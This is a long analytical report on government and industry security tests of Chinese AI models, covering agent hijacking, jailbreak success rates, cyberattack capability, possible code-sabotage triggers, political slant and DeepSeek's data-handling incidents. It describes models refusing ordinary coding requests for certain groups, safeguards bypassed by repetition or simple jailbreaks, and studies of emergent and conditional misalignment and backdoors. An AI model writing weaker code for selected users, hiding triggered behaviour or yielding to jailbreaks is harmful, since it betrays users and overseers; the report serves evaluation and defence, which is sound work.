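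In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI answered the charge of choosing convenient tests by saying that it had fixed its list of benchmarks beforehand. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train on the questions but also means that DeepSeek and outside researchers cannot check them.

This time the Chinese model, V4 Pro, cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. CAISI's decision to publish this result suggests that it was not trying to make every result favour American companies.

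### Better security in GLM-5.2

CAISI examined security again in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its report on Zhipu's model. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They used a compressed version, apparently the same one that Zhipu serves to users, and reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check their setup. They did not test Zhipu's hosted service and warned that its results might differ.

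GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, with overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI tested the model's resistance to hijacking in two ways, using a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents.

First, the testers tried 31 publicly known attacks. They used a practice set to pick the best attack for each combination of malicious task and hiding place, then used it on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Next, an automated system invented attacks for each model and improved them over many rounds. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test used only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence about attacks in general.

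GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaking better than DeepSeek did. CAISI asked it for help with 30 clearly malicious hacking tasks, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

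The American models had an advantage in these security tests because CAISI left their developers' external filters on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The tests fairly compare what customers get by default, but they cannot show whether GLM's weights are worse than the American ones. A company using GLM could add its own filters. Someone who wanted to misuse it could run it without filters and also remove its trained refusals, so CAISI treated its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

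These results weaken any general claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack. DeepSeek's 2025 models were, but less than a year later GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack that CAISI tried. CAISI published no slant results for GLM-5.2.

### Attack capability and Kimi K3

By mid-2026, government testers were concentrating on how well Chinese models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, matching CAISI's estimate of its cyber ability. The agreement between the British and American institutes makes it less likely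 that American bias produced the result.

The models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July, before the weights were due. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

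One of these was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

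The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders or working alarms, so a real company's network should be harder to break into. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

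These results matter greatly to people defending networks, but they say little about whether using K3 would harm a customer.

### GLM-5.3 and a test that nearly missed its ability

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

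*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits from this contrast because it sells a competing product and argues for restricting models with advanced cyber capabilities.

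Japan has no company competing with Zhipu at this level, and its AI Safety Institute confirmed that the model was capable. However, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 initially scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench in the institute's evaluation, well below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80.

The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an attack for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed three settings that controlled how the software around the model handled its reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score then rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2 reached 3.37. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. Since the testers changed all three settings at once, they could not tell which one mattered most.

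CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was higher, at about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed one. Zhipu reported about 8.7. The three results broadly agree, and none suggests that CAISI invented a threat. The failed first attempt shows that a low score does not prove a model is harmless, because a faulty set-up had hidden more than nine-tenths of the model's measured ability.

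The Japanese institute also cautioned that it tested V8 alone, without the other defences of a real browser, and that GLM-5.3 might have seen descriptions of the known flaws during training. The score therefore does not show that the model can find new flaws or break into an up-to-date browser.

### Were the tests too slow?

Some critics can object that CAISI's reports serve American competitive interests, and others that they come too late. A test that follows the release of a model's weights comes too late to prevent misuse. CAISI reported on R1 more than eight months after its release and on Kimi K2 Thinking after 36 days. Its report on GLM-5.3 came 34 days after the model was announced and about 20 days after the weights were released.

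A company choosing a model is in a better position, since it can wait a month. But new versions arrive quickly. CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 within 
22 days of the model's release, and Zhipu announced the successor 37 days later, so anyone who upgraded needed new security results.

The institutes published their results on Kimi K3 within a week of its release, but at that speed they tested only its cyber abilities. They did not measure how easily an attacker could hijack an agent running on K3, which would have been more useful to a business.

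### China's tests of its own models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested Chinese models since 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes a July 2025 round that assessed the security of models used for coding. The round covered nine Qwen models, four GLM models and two DeepSeek models. CAICT rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

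These ratings are evidence that concern about the security of Chinese models is more than an American talking point. But they are of little use to buyers, because CAICT kept most of the results anonymous. An insurer, for example, could not tell which two models were rated high-risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced three times as much harmful output when testers tried to provoke it.

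Some findings were about a named model, DeepSeek R1. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that R1 produced before its answers. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could use such a prompt to waste a company's computing power, and the attack would look like an ordinary fault.

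Chinese and American testers sometimes define a safe answer differently. China's rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", so an answer that repeats the official line could pass a Chinese content test but be counted as slanted in CAISI's. The two countries' tests of hacking or hijacking should be easier to compare if CAICT publishes the models' names.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. Companies that expect a bad result may prefer not to register.

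### No published test for backdoors

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directed CAISI to examine rival countries' AI for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence, including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behaviour. It also directed CAISI to assess capabilities, adoption and international competition, which is why CAISI's security reports contain market figures. CAISI has published results on every part of this assignment except backdoors.

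| Model and date of report | Capability | Unintended vulnerability and weak safeguards | Slant | Evidence of deliberate sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 (September 2025) | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | R1-0528 12 times as likely to obey hijackers; complied with 94% of jailbroken requests | Four times as many party narratives as American models | No test reported |
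| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Best Chinese model at release | No result published | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | No test reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About eight months behind | No result published | No result published | No test reported |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Similar to GPT-5.2 | Resisted all public hijacking attacks; never refused to build exploits | No result published | No test reported |
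| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Above GLM-5.2 in cyber, below the American frontier | Safeguards did not stop cyberattack tasks | No result published | No test reported |
| GLM-5.3 (September 2026) | Most cyber-capable open-weight model | Safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of attempts, according to Fasano and colleagues | No result published | No test reported |

The vulnerability results do not show whether a model has a backdoor. A model that resisted every instruction the testers planted could still write insecure code whenever its prompt contained a secret phrase. V3.1's tendency to follow instructions from strangers made it dangerous to use as an agent, but did not suggest that DeepSeek had made it vulnerable on purpose.

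CAISI had the weights of several of these models, so it could have tried a scanner. The result might not have meant much, because Microsoft's researchers had tested their scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion. CAISI may also have run tests that it did not publish. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes one company's attempt to find out whether particular words made the code DeepSeek generated less secure.

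Some advocates of restrictions have drawn broader conclusions than the results support. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, describes CAISI's first five reports as "finding significant security vulnerabilities and deep ideological alignment" with the Chinese Communist Party. Only two of the five measured that alignment, and one of those found little of it in Kimi's English answers. The article calls on the government to gather stronger evidence, which would have to include tests of the newer models for political slant and a search for backdoors.

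## Tests of whether models treat some users or topics worse

Two American companies have tested whether Chinese models write worse code for people or organisations that Beijing might want to harm. CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity software, tested DeepSeek-R1, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested four newer models. People who suspect deliberate harm often cite the results, although neither company claims to have proved sabotage.

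### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or hosted service could affect the answers. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It gave R1 each task with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The plain version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

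CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the instruction, including the plain one, and ran each of 50 tasks five times with every version, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The added words did not change what the program had to do, so they should not have affected its security.

Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the grader, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The grader was right 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

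With the plain instruction, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also led to less secure code.

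In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to process PayPal payments for a Tibetan financial institution. R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and handled customers' data unsafely, and the code was not valid PHP. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for Uyghurs that let anyone open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated that request several times and found serious flaws every time, while the websites R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

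R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's weights. The evidence that R1 treated Falun Gong differently is therefore much stronger for refusals than for insecure code.

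### How strong is the Tibet result?

Running 50 tasks five times each gives 250 programs per setting. Of those, 27.2% is exactly 68 programs, and the plain instruction's 19% is about 48, a difference of about 20 programs.

A z-score compares a difference with the amount of variation that chance would normally produce. If the 250 programs in each setting were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

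√(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.038

where 0.231 is the vulnerability rate in the two settings combined. The observed difference is 0.082, so z is 0.082 ÷ 0.038, or about 2.2. Chance would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 3% of the time.

That would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had made only this comparison, but it had 120 settings to compare with the plain instruction. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of them would look significant by chance even if none of the added words mattered, and about three of those six would show worse code.

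The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes about 0.0004, which requires a z-score of about 3.5. A setting would need a vulnerability rate of roughly 33% to reach that score, so the Tibet result falls well short. CrowdStrike reported several "statistically significant deviations" but did not name its test, give p-values or say whether it had corrected for multiple comparisons.

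However, CrowdStrike found less secure code in settings involving Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which are the subjects someone would have predicted beforehand. A chance result would be as likely for a European carmaker as for Tibet, so chance is a less likely explanation. Combining related settings would also give a much stronger test. If ten Tibet settings averaged 27.2% and ten matching settings without Tibet averaged 19%, z would be about 6.9. CrowdStrike has the data for this calculation but did not publish the rates for most settings.

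All 120 comparisons use the same 250 programs as their baseline, so similar results for related words do not confirm each other fully independently. If R1 happened to write unusually secure code for that baseline, every other setting would look worse.

The plain instruction may not be the right baseline for Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Washington Post's earlier account of the data, which gave a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general, or exactly 57 programs out of 250. If that rate comes from the same setting without a place name, adding Tibet produced only 11 more vulnerable programs. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time (z-score about 1.1).

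The rate for control systems run by the Islamic State was much higher, at 42.1%. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, which would leave fewer than 100 programs to grade. Even so, the z-score against other control systems would be about 3.6, just above the strict threshold. This is the largest published effect, but it is not clear evidence of Chinese political influence, because the Islamic State is not a particular enemy of Beijing and Western models also refuse to help it.

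These calculations treat the programs as independent, but five attempts at the same task tend to be similar. Comparing the settings task by task would be more accurate, and could make the evidence look stronger or weaker.

### An unsuccessful replication

The researcher gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, described four attempts to reproduce the effect with a colleague:

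- They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, and had a language model grade the code from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the grades with simple yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.
- They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general.
- They ran 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a public set of security tests that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model.

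None of the attempts showed a noticeable difference. In the general programming tests, R1 solved the problems normally even when the prompt described a company promoting Falun Gong. It began refusing only when the researchers added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

This is useful evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. If CrowdStrike's figures of 19% and 27.2% were exactly right, a test with 100 programs per setting would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time, and a test with 282 would find one about 64% of the time.

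In the first attempt, about 85% of R1's programs were also rated vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. A commenter who read the answers agreed that the code was insecure. The difference from CrowdStrike's 19% is probably due to different tasks or standards for calling code vulnerable. gersonkroiz acknowledged that the researchers had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details that might matter.

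### Booz Allen's test of four newer models

For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Booz Allen tested Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026. It asked them to write programs, add features to existing ones and find ten planted flaws. It varied how it described the customer and compared the results for a US government agency with those for an unspecified customer. It also counted how often the models refused to write code for American agencies on subjects sensitive to Beijing.

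| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusal rate on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The results varied widely among the Chinese models. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, lower than Claude's. This test therefore gives a buyer choosing on code security alone no reason to reject Kimi for being Chinese.

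Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists eight tasks, 27 customer descriptions, two languages and five longer user profiles. The firm repeated some tests up to 15 times. It counted 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, and blamed refusals for the difference. Refusals alone seem unlikely to explain it, since the five models' average refusal rate was only 35% even on politically sensitive tasks. The missing runs may include the Chinese-language ones, which Booz Allen was still analysing.

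Each model had about 200 scored runs on average, which is few for so many tasks and customers. Booz Allen did not define its vulnerability score or publish the number of programs behind each percentage, a margin of error or a significance test.

Suppose each percentage came from 15 programs for a neutral customer and 15 for a government one, and the neutral programs contained 30 flaws in total. A 20% increase would mean 36 flaws, which could easily happen by chance. A 130% increase would mean 69, which would rarely happen by chance if the flaws were independent. But one bad design decision can cause several flaws, which makes large chance differences more likely. The Qwen figure is worth following up, but the DeepSeek and MiniMax figures may be noise.

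The prompts compared may also have differed in more than the customer's identity. In Booz Allen's longer profiles, the American user worked for a defence contractor whose code had to meet strict security standards, while the neutral user gave no security guidance. If the firm used these profiles for the published comparison, Claude may have written safer code because the American profile required it. Qwen's worse score would then be more surprising, unless Qwen responded by writing a longer program with more places for flaws. However, the chart's label refers to a short prompt that mentions only a federal agency.

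Booz Allen also tested prompts that named a Chinese government agency but did not publish the vulnerability scores for those prompts. The scores would show whether Qwen wrote worse code for American agencies in particular or for government agencies in general.

For refusals, the firm did use a foreign comparison. It asked the models for similar tools aimed at China and at Russia, such as software to detect each country's hackers. This is a good way to tell a political refusal from a general reluctance to do military or security work. But the firm claims in its appendix that every Chinese model refused every China version and accepted every Russia version, which cannot be right if DeepSeek refused only 8% of the sensitive tasks. Also, two of the 11 China prompts in the appendix have no Russian counterpart.

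Booz Allen acknowledged that it had no proof the flaws were deliberate and that its results came from a single experiment. It nevertheless called the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated" and used the word "tradecraft", and both terms suggest intent. Its evidence was that standard scanners missed the flaws and deeper security testing found them, but the same can happen with subtle, ordinary mistakes.

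Both firms have a commercial interest in these findings. CrowdStrike sells products that protect companies from attacks, including attacks on AI systems. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology services to the US government, and its report recommends a ban on untrusted models and promotes the firm's ability to test them.

A later test gives some support to the Qwen result. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Qwen3-Coder's programs were 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor than when it was a Chinese organisation. This comparison is a better test of the effect of nationality, although the effect is much smaller than Booz Allen's 130%.

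DeepSeek-R1 seems to have behaved differently. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. If both findings are correct, the two models do not both write worse code for Americans, as they might if Beijing had ordered it.

### Political slant in Chinese and Western models

The evidence of slant in Chinese models is much stronger for their political answers than for the code they write. CAISI found political slant in DeepSeek's models and in Kimi's Chinese-language answers, and academic researchers have studied where it comes from.

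Some of the suppression comes from the hosted service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service, using Chinese prompts on 646 sensitive topics. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's app that can interrupt or overwrite an answer after the model has begun it.

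Some of R1's censorship is in the model's weights, so it remains in local copies. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that censored responses from local copies were either refusals or standard positive statements about China, both given without R1's usual reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that this censorship appears in several languages and passes to smaller models distilled from R1.

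*Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that independent groups have made R1 answer sensitive questions by fine-tuning it on uncensored answers or by editing the weights most closely linked to its censorship. The altered models kept most of their reasoning ability.

Models from developers outside China can be slanted too. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared four Chinese and three Western models, all run locally, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. They described disputes between two countries to the models, such as the shooting down of an aircraft that had strayed across a border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. To help separate real preferences from a habit of choosing the first answer, they also asked which had acted less justifiably, and swapped the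 countries' names and roles.

The researchers measured each model's preference for China in log-odds, where zero is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training, which was not clearly different from neutral, and +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. After post-training, all three Western models were less favourable to China than before, while three of the four Chinese models were more favourable. The exception was 01.AI's Yi.

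Six of the seven models moved in the direction their makers' nationality would suggest. With so few models, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. A test that accounted for the sizes of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032). However, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and all the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Bladon and Bent concluded that the preferences come from post-training, but acknowledged that the earlier versions might have had preferences their questions did not bring out. Training data can also matter. A study in Nature, described by Fortune (2026), found Chinese state media in AI training data and evidence that this material can influence answers about China. It could affect American models too.

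Fortune also reports on tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. When the board asked American companies' models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, to criticise a government, they refused more than twice as often if that government restricted political speech. A Western model can therefore favour an authoritarian government even if nobody at its developer wants it to.

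### Why a model might write worse code for some users

If the effect on code is real, a deliberate backdoor could explain it, since a developer could train a model to write slightly weaker code for selected customers. But an attacker would usually want a particular flaw that works reliably, whereas R1's programs for Tibet had ordinary mistakes, including code that would not run, and most were not vulnerable at all. Few customers would tell a coding model that they belonged to a group Beijing dislikes, and R1's frequent refusals would draw attention to any sabotage aimed at Falun Gong.

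When the Washington Post first reported the study, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts listed deliberate sabotage among the possible explanations. In its November account, CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, though it said it lacked the information to determine the cause. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, described the study in more alarming terms, writing that it highlighted growing threats of influence and cyber espionage from Chinese open-source models.

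CrowdStrike preferred the theory that the insecure code was a side effect of censorship training. If DeepSeek taught R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong, the model might have learned to behave badly more broadly when those words appear. CrowdStrike compared this to "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

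DeepSeek's models seem prone to wider misalignment after training on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers trained 12 open-weight models on such code, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B consistently became misaligned in other ways. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless answers. It then looked normal in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when its system prompt mentioned coding. A model can therefore behave badly in a particular context even if nobody planned a trigger.

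These experiments started with insecure code and looked for bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike's theory is the reverse, that political training makes the code worse, so the experiments make it plausible but don't test it. The worse code could also be a side effect of uneven training data. The Washington Post's report suggested that the code R1 learned from might be poorer for projects connected with Tibet than for American ones.

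The added words might also have worsened the code simply because they were irrelevant. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested for this effect by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 1,055 programming problems and describing the user's nationality, gender and experience in 18 different ways. Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems with no description and an average of 66.0% with one.

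All 18 descriptions lowered Gemini's score. Eight of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, but only one remained so after Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Gpt-oss did better with every description. The researchers found no consistent pattern in security flaws, so the experiment does not reproduce CrowdStrike's effect. But it shows that irrelevant details about a user can change an American model's code, and that uncorrected results can greatly overstate how many of those details matter.

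Prompt changes unrelated to Chinese politics can have much larger effects. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that ten models all wrote less secure code as the instructions became less clear and complete. The rate of one type of flaw, poor error handling, rose from 23% to 59%. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), three models wrote construction-safety programs. The programs contained invented variables 65% of the time when the user was a safety manager and 87% of the time when the user was a construction worker.

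If a full analysis confirmed that the worst results cluster around subjects that Beijing censors, general sensitivity would not explain that pattern. But CrowdStrike did not publish its trigger results for the Western models, which would have helped to show how much general sensitivity contributes.

Scoring errors could produce such a pattern even if the code did not change. CrowdStrike's grader was wrong about 9% of the time, and the difference between the Tibet and plain settings was only 8 percentage points. Errors equally common in both settings would usually make a real difference look smaller. But comments about Tibet in the code might have led the grader to score it more harshly, and CrowdStrike did not say whether it had hidden such clues.

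### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Uncensored versions of R1 make a more informative experiment possible. Researchers could give the same tasks to the original R1, an uncensored version and a third copy fine-tuned for the same length of time on unrelated material. The third copy would show whether any change came from removing the censorship or just from further training.

The researchers would use three kinds of customer description: ones that are sensitive in China, ones that are equally unusual but politically neutral, and a plain one. Tibet might be paired with Bhutan. They would then remove every clue to the customer from the finished code and try to break into the programs, rather than rely on a language model to judge them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

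| Explanation | Neutral but unusual customers | Uncensored R1 | Tests that hide the customer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoor | Little effect | Effect may remain | Effect remains, perhaps with the same flaw recurring |
| Side effect of censorship training | Little effect | Effect shrinks | Effect remains |
| General sensitivity to odd context | About as much effect as Tibet | Effect remains | Effect remains |
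| Scoring error | Depends on what misleads the grader | Depends on what misleads the grader | Effect disappears |

The experiment would need more programs per setting than CrowdStrike used. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a single planned comparison, researchers would need about 410 independent programs per setting if the rise were from 19% to 27.2%, and about 1,500 if it were from 22.8% to 27.2%. Even then, the experiment could not rule out a backdoor triggered by untested words or one designed to look like a side effect.

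A company considering one of these models can run a simpler test without finding the cause. It can compare the code the model writes under the company's real system prompt with the code it writes under a neutral one, and with another model's code. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time even when the prompt didn't mention subjects like Tibet, so its users would need to check the code whatever they told it about themselves. Avoiding such subjects would not prevent these vulnerabilities, although Lawfare suggested that DeepSeek users who do so "should be fine".

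## What has been observed in live services and real incidents

CrowdStrike ran R1 itself so that DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. But most people use DeepSeek through its app or website, and testing the weights cannot show what the company does with their prompts. In January 2025 the app became the most downloaded on the iPhone, and security companies and data regulators began looking into it.

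### DeepSeek's open database and iPhone app

The cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses that month and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, which included users' chats in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database, but somebody else may have copied the chats first. Any country's spies could have read them without help from DeepSeek or the Chinese government. DeepSeek is unlikely to have left the database open on purpose, since it exposed the company's own keys.

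NowSecure (2025), which sells security tests for mobile apps, ran the iPhone app on real devices and recorded its traffic. The app had switched off an Apple safeguard against unencrypted connections. It sent some device details, such as the phone's language and operating system, unencrypted, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read or alter them. It encrypted some other data with an outdated method and a key written into the app, where an attacker could find it.

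NowSecure listed prompts among the data at risk, but its examples of unencrypted data contained only device and registration details, and the chat addresses it recorded used encrypted connections. The unencrypted data is good evidence of careless engineering but weak evidence of anything worse. NowSecure's co-founder, Andrew Hoog, said DeepSeek was neglecting basic security practices "either intentionally or unintentionally", according to AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers*.

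The app also sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. One Volcengine address led to a server that appeared to be in the United States, but that location offers little reassurance because a company can read data on its American servers from China. NowSecure advised businesses to remove the app, but suggested they could still run the model themselves or use it through a host such as Microsoft.

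### What the South Korean and Italian regulators found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated data that DeepSeek had deliberately sent to other companies. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), DeepSeek sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February 2025. It did not ask for consent or mention the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance affiliate that runs Volcengine, received users' prompts and details of their devices.

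DeepSeek said that it used Volcengine, a ByteDance affiliate, to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcengine was legally separate from ByteDance. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, replied that neither purpose required sending users' prompts to Volcengine.

The commission's estimate that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users is probably too high. It equals DeepSeek's daily users in South Korea, about 50,000, multiplied by 30 days, which would count the same person 30 times if they used the app every day.

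Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) quotes Nam Seok, head of the commission's investigation division, as pointing out that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad. DeepSeek's offence was sending it without telling users or getting their permission. On 17 March it began letting users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and on 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcengine. It also deleted a privacy policy clause about recording the rhythm of users' typing, and said it had never recorded this.

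The PIPC also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred. On 28 April, after accepting some of the recommendations, the company published a privacy policy in Korean and made the app available again, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Outsiders can watch an app's traffic to check that it has stopped sending data to a particular company, but it is much harder for them to check that a company in Beijing has deleted its copies.

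Italy's data regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, had acted three months earlier and got less cooperation. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to European data protection law. In its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, the Garante (2025) rejected this argument because people in Italy could still use the website. It found that DeepSeek had not properly explained its legal grounds for using personal data, had appointed no representative in the EU, and stored users' data in China without the safeguards that European law requires. The regulator relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy for the storage location.

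Italy's data protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, but had trouble enforcing the order because the company had no European office. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the regulator was seeking help from the communications authority, and described the word "blocks" in the regulator's January announcement as optimistic in hindsight.

### What Chinese law lets the state demand

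Neither regulator reported that the Chinese government had obtained anyone's prompts. Their findings still worry Western officials, because several Chinese laws require companies to help the security services.

The best known of these laws is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" help. Article 28 lets the authorities detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing lawful intelligence work, or prosecute them if the obstruction is a crime.

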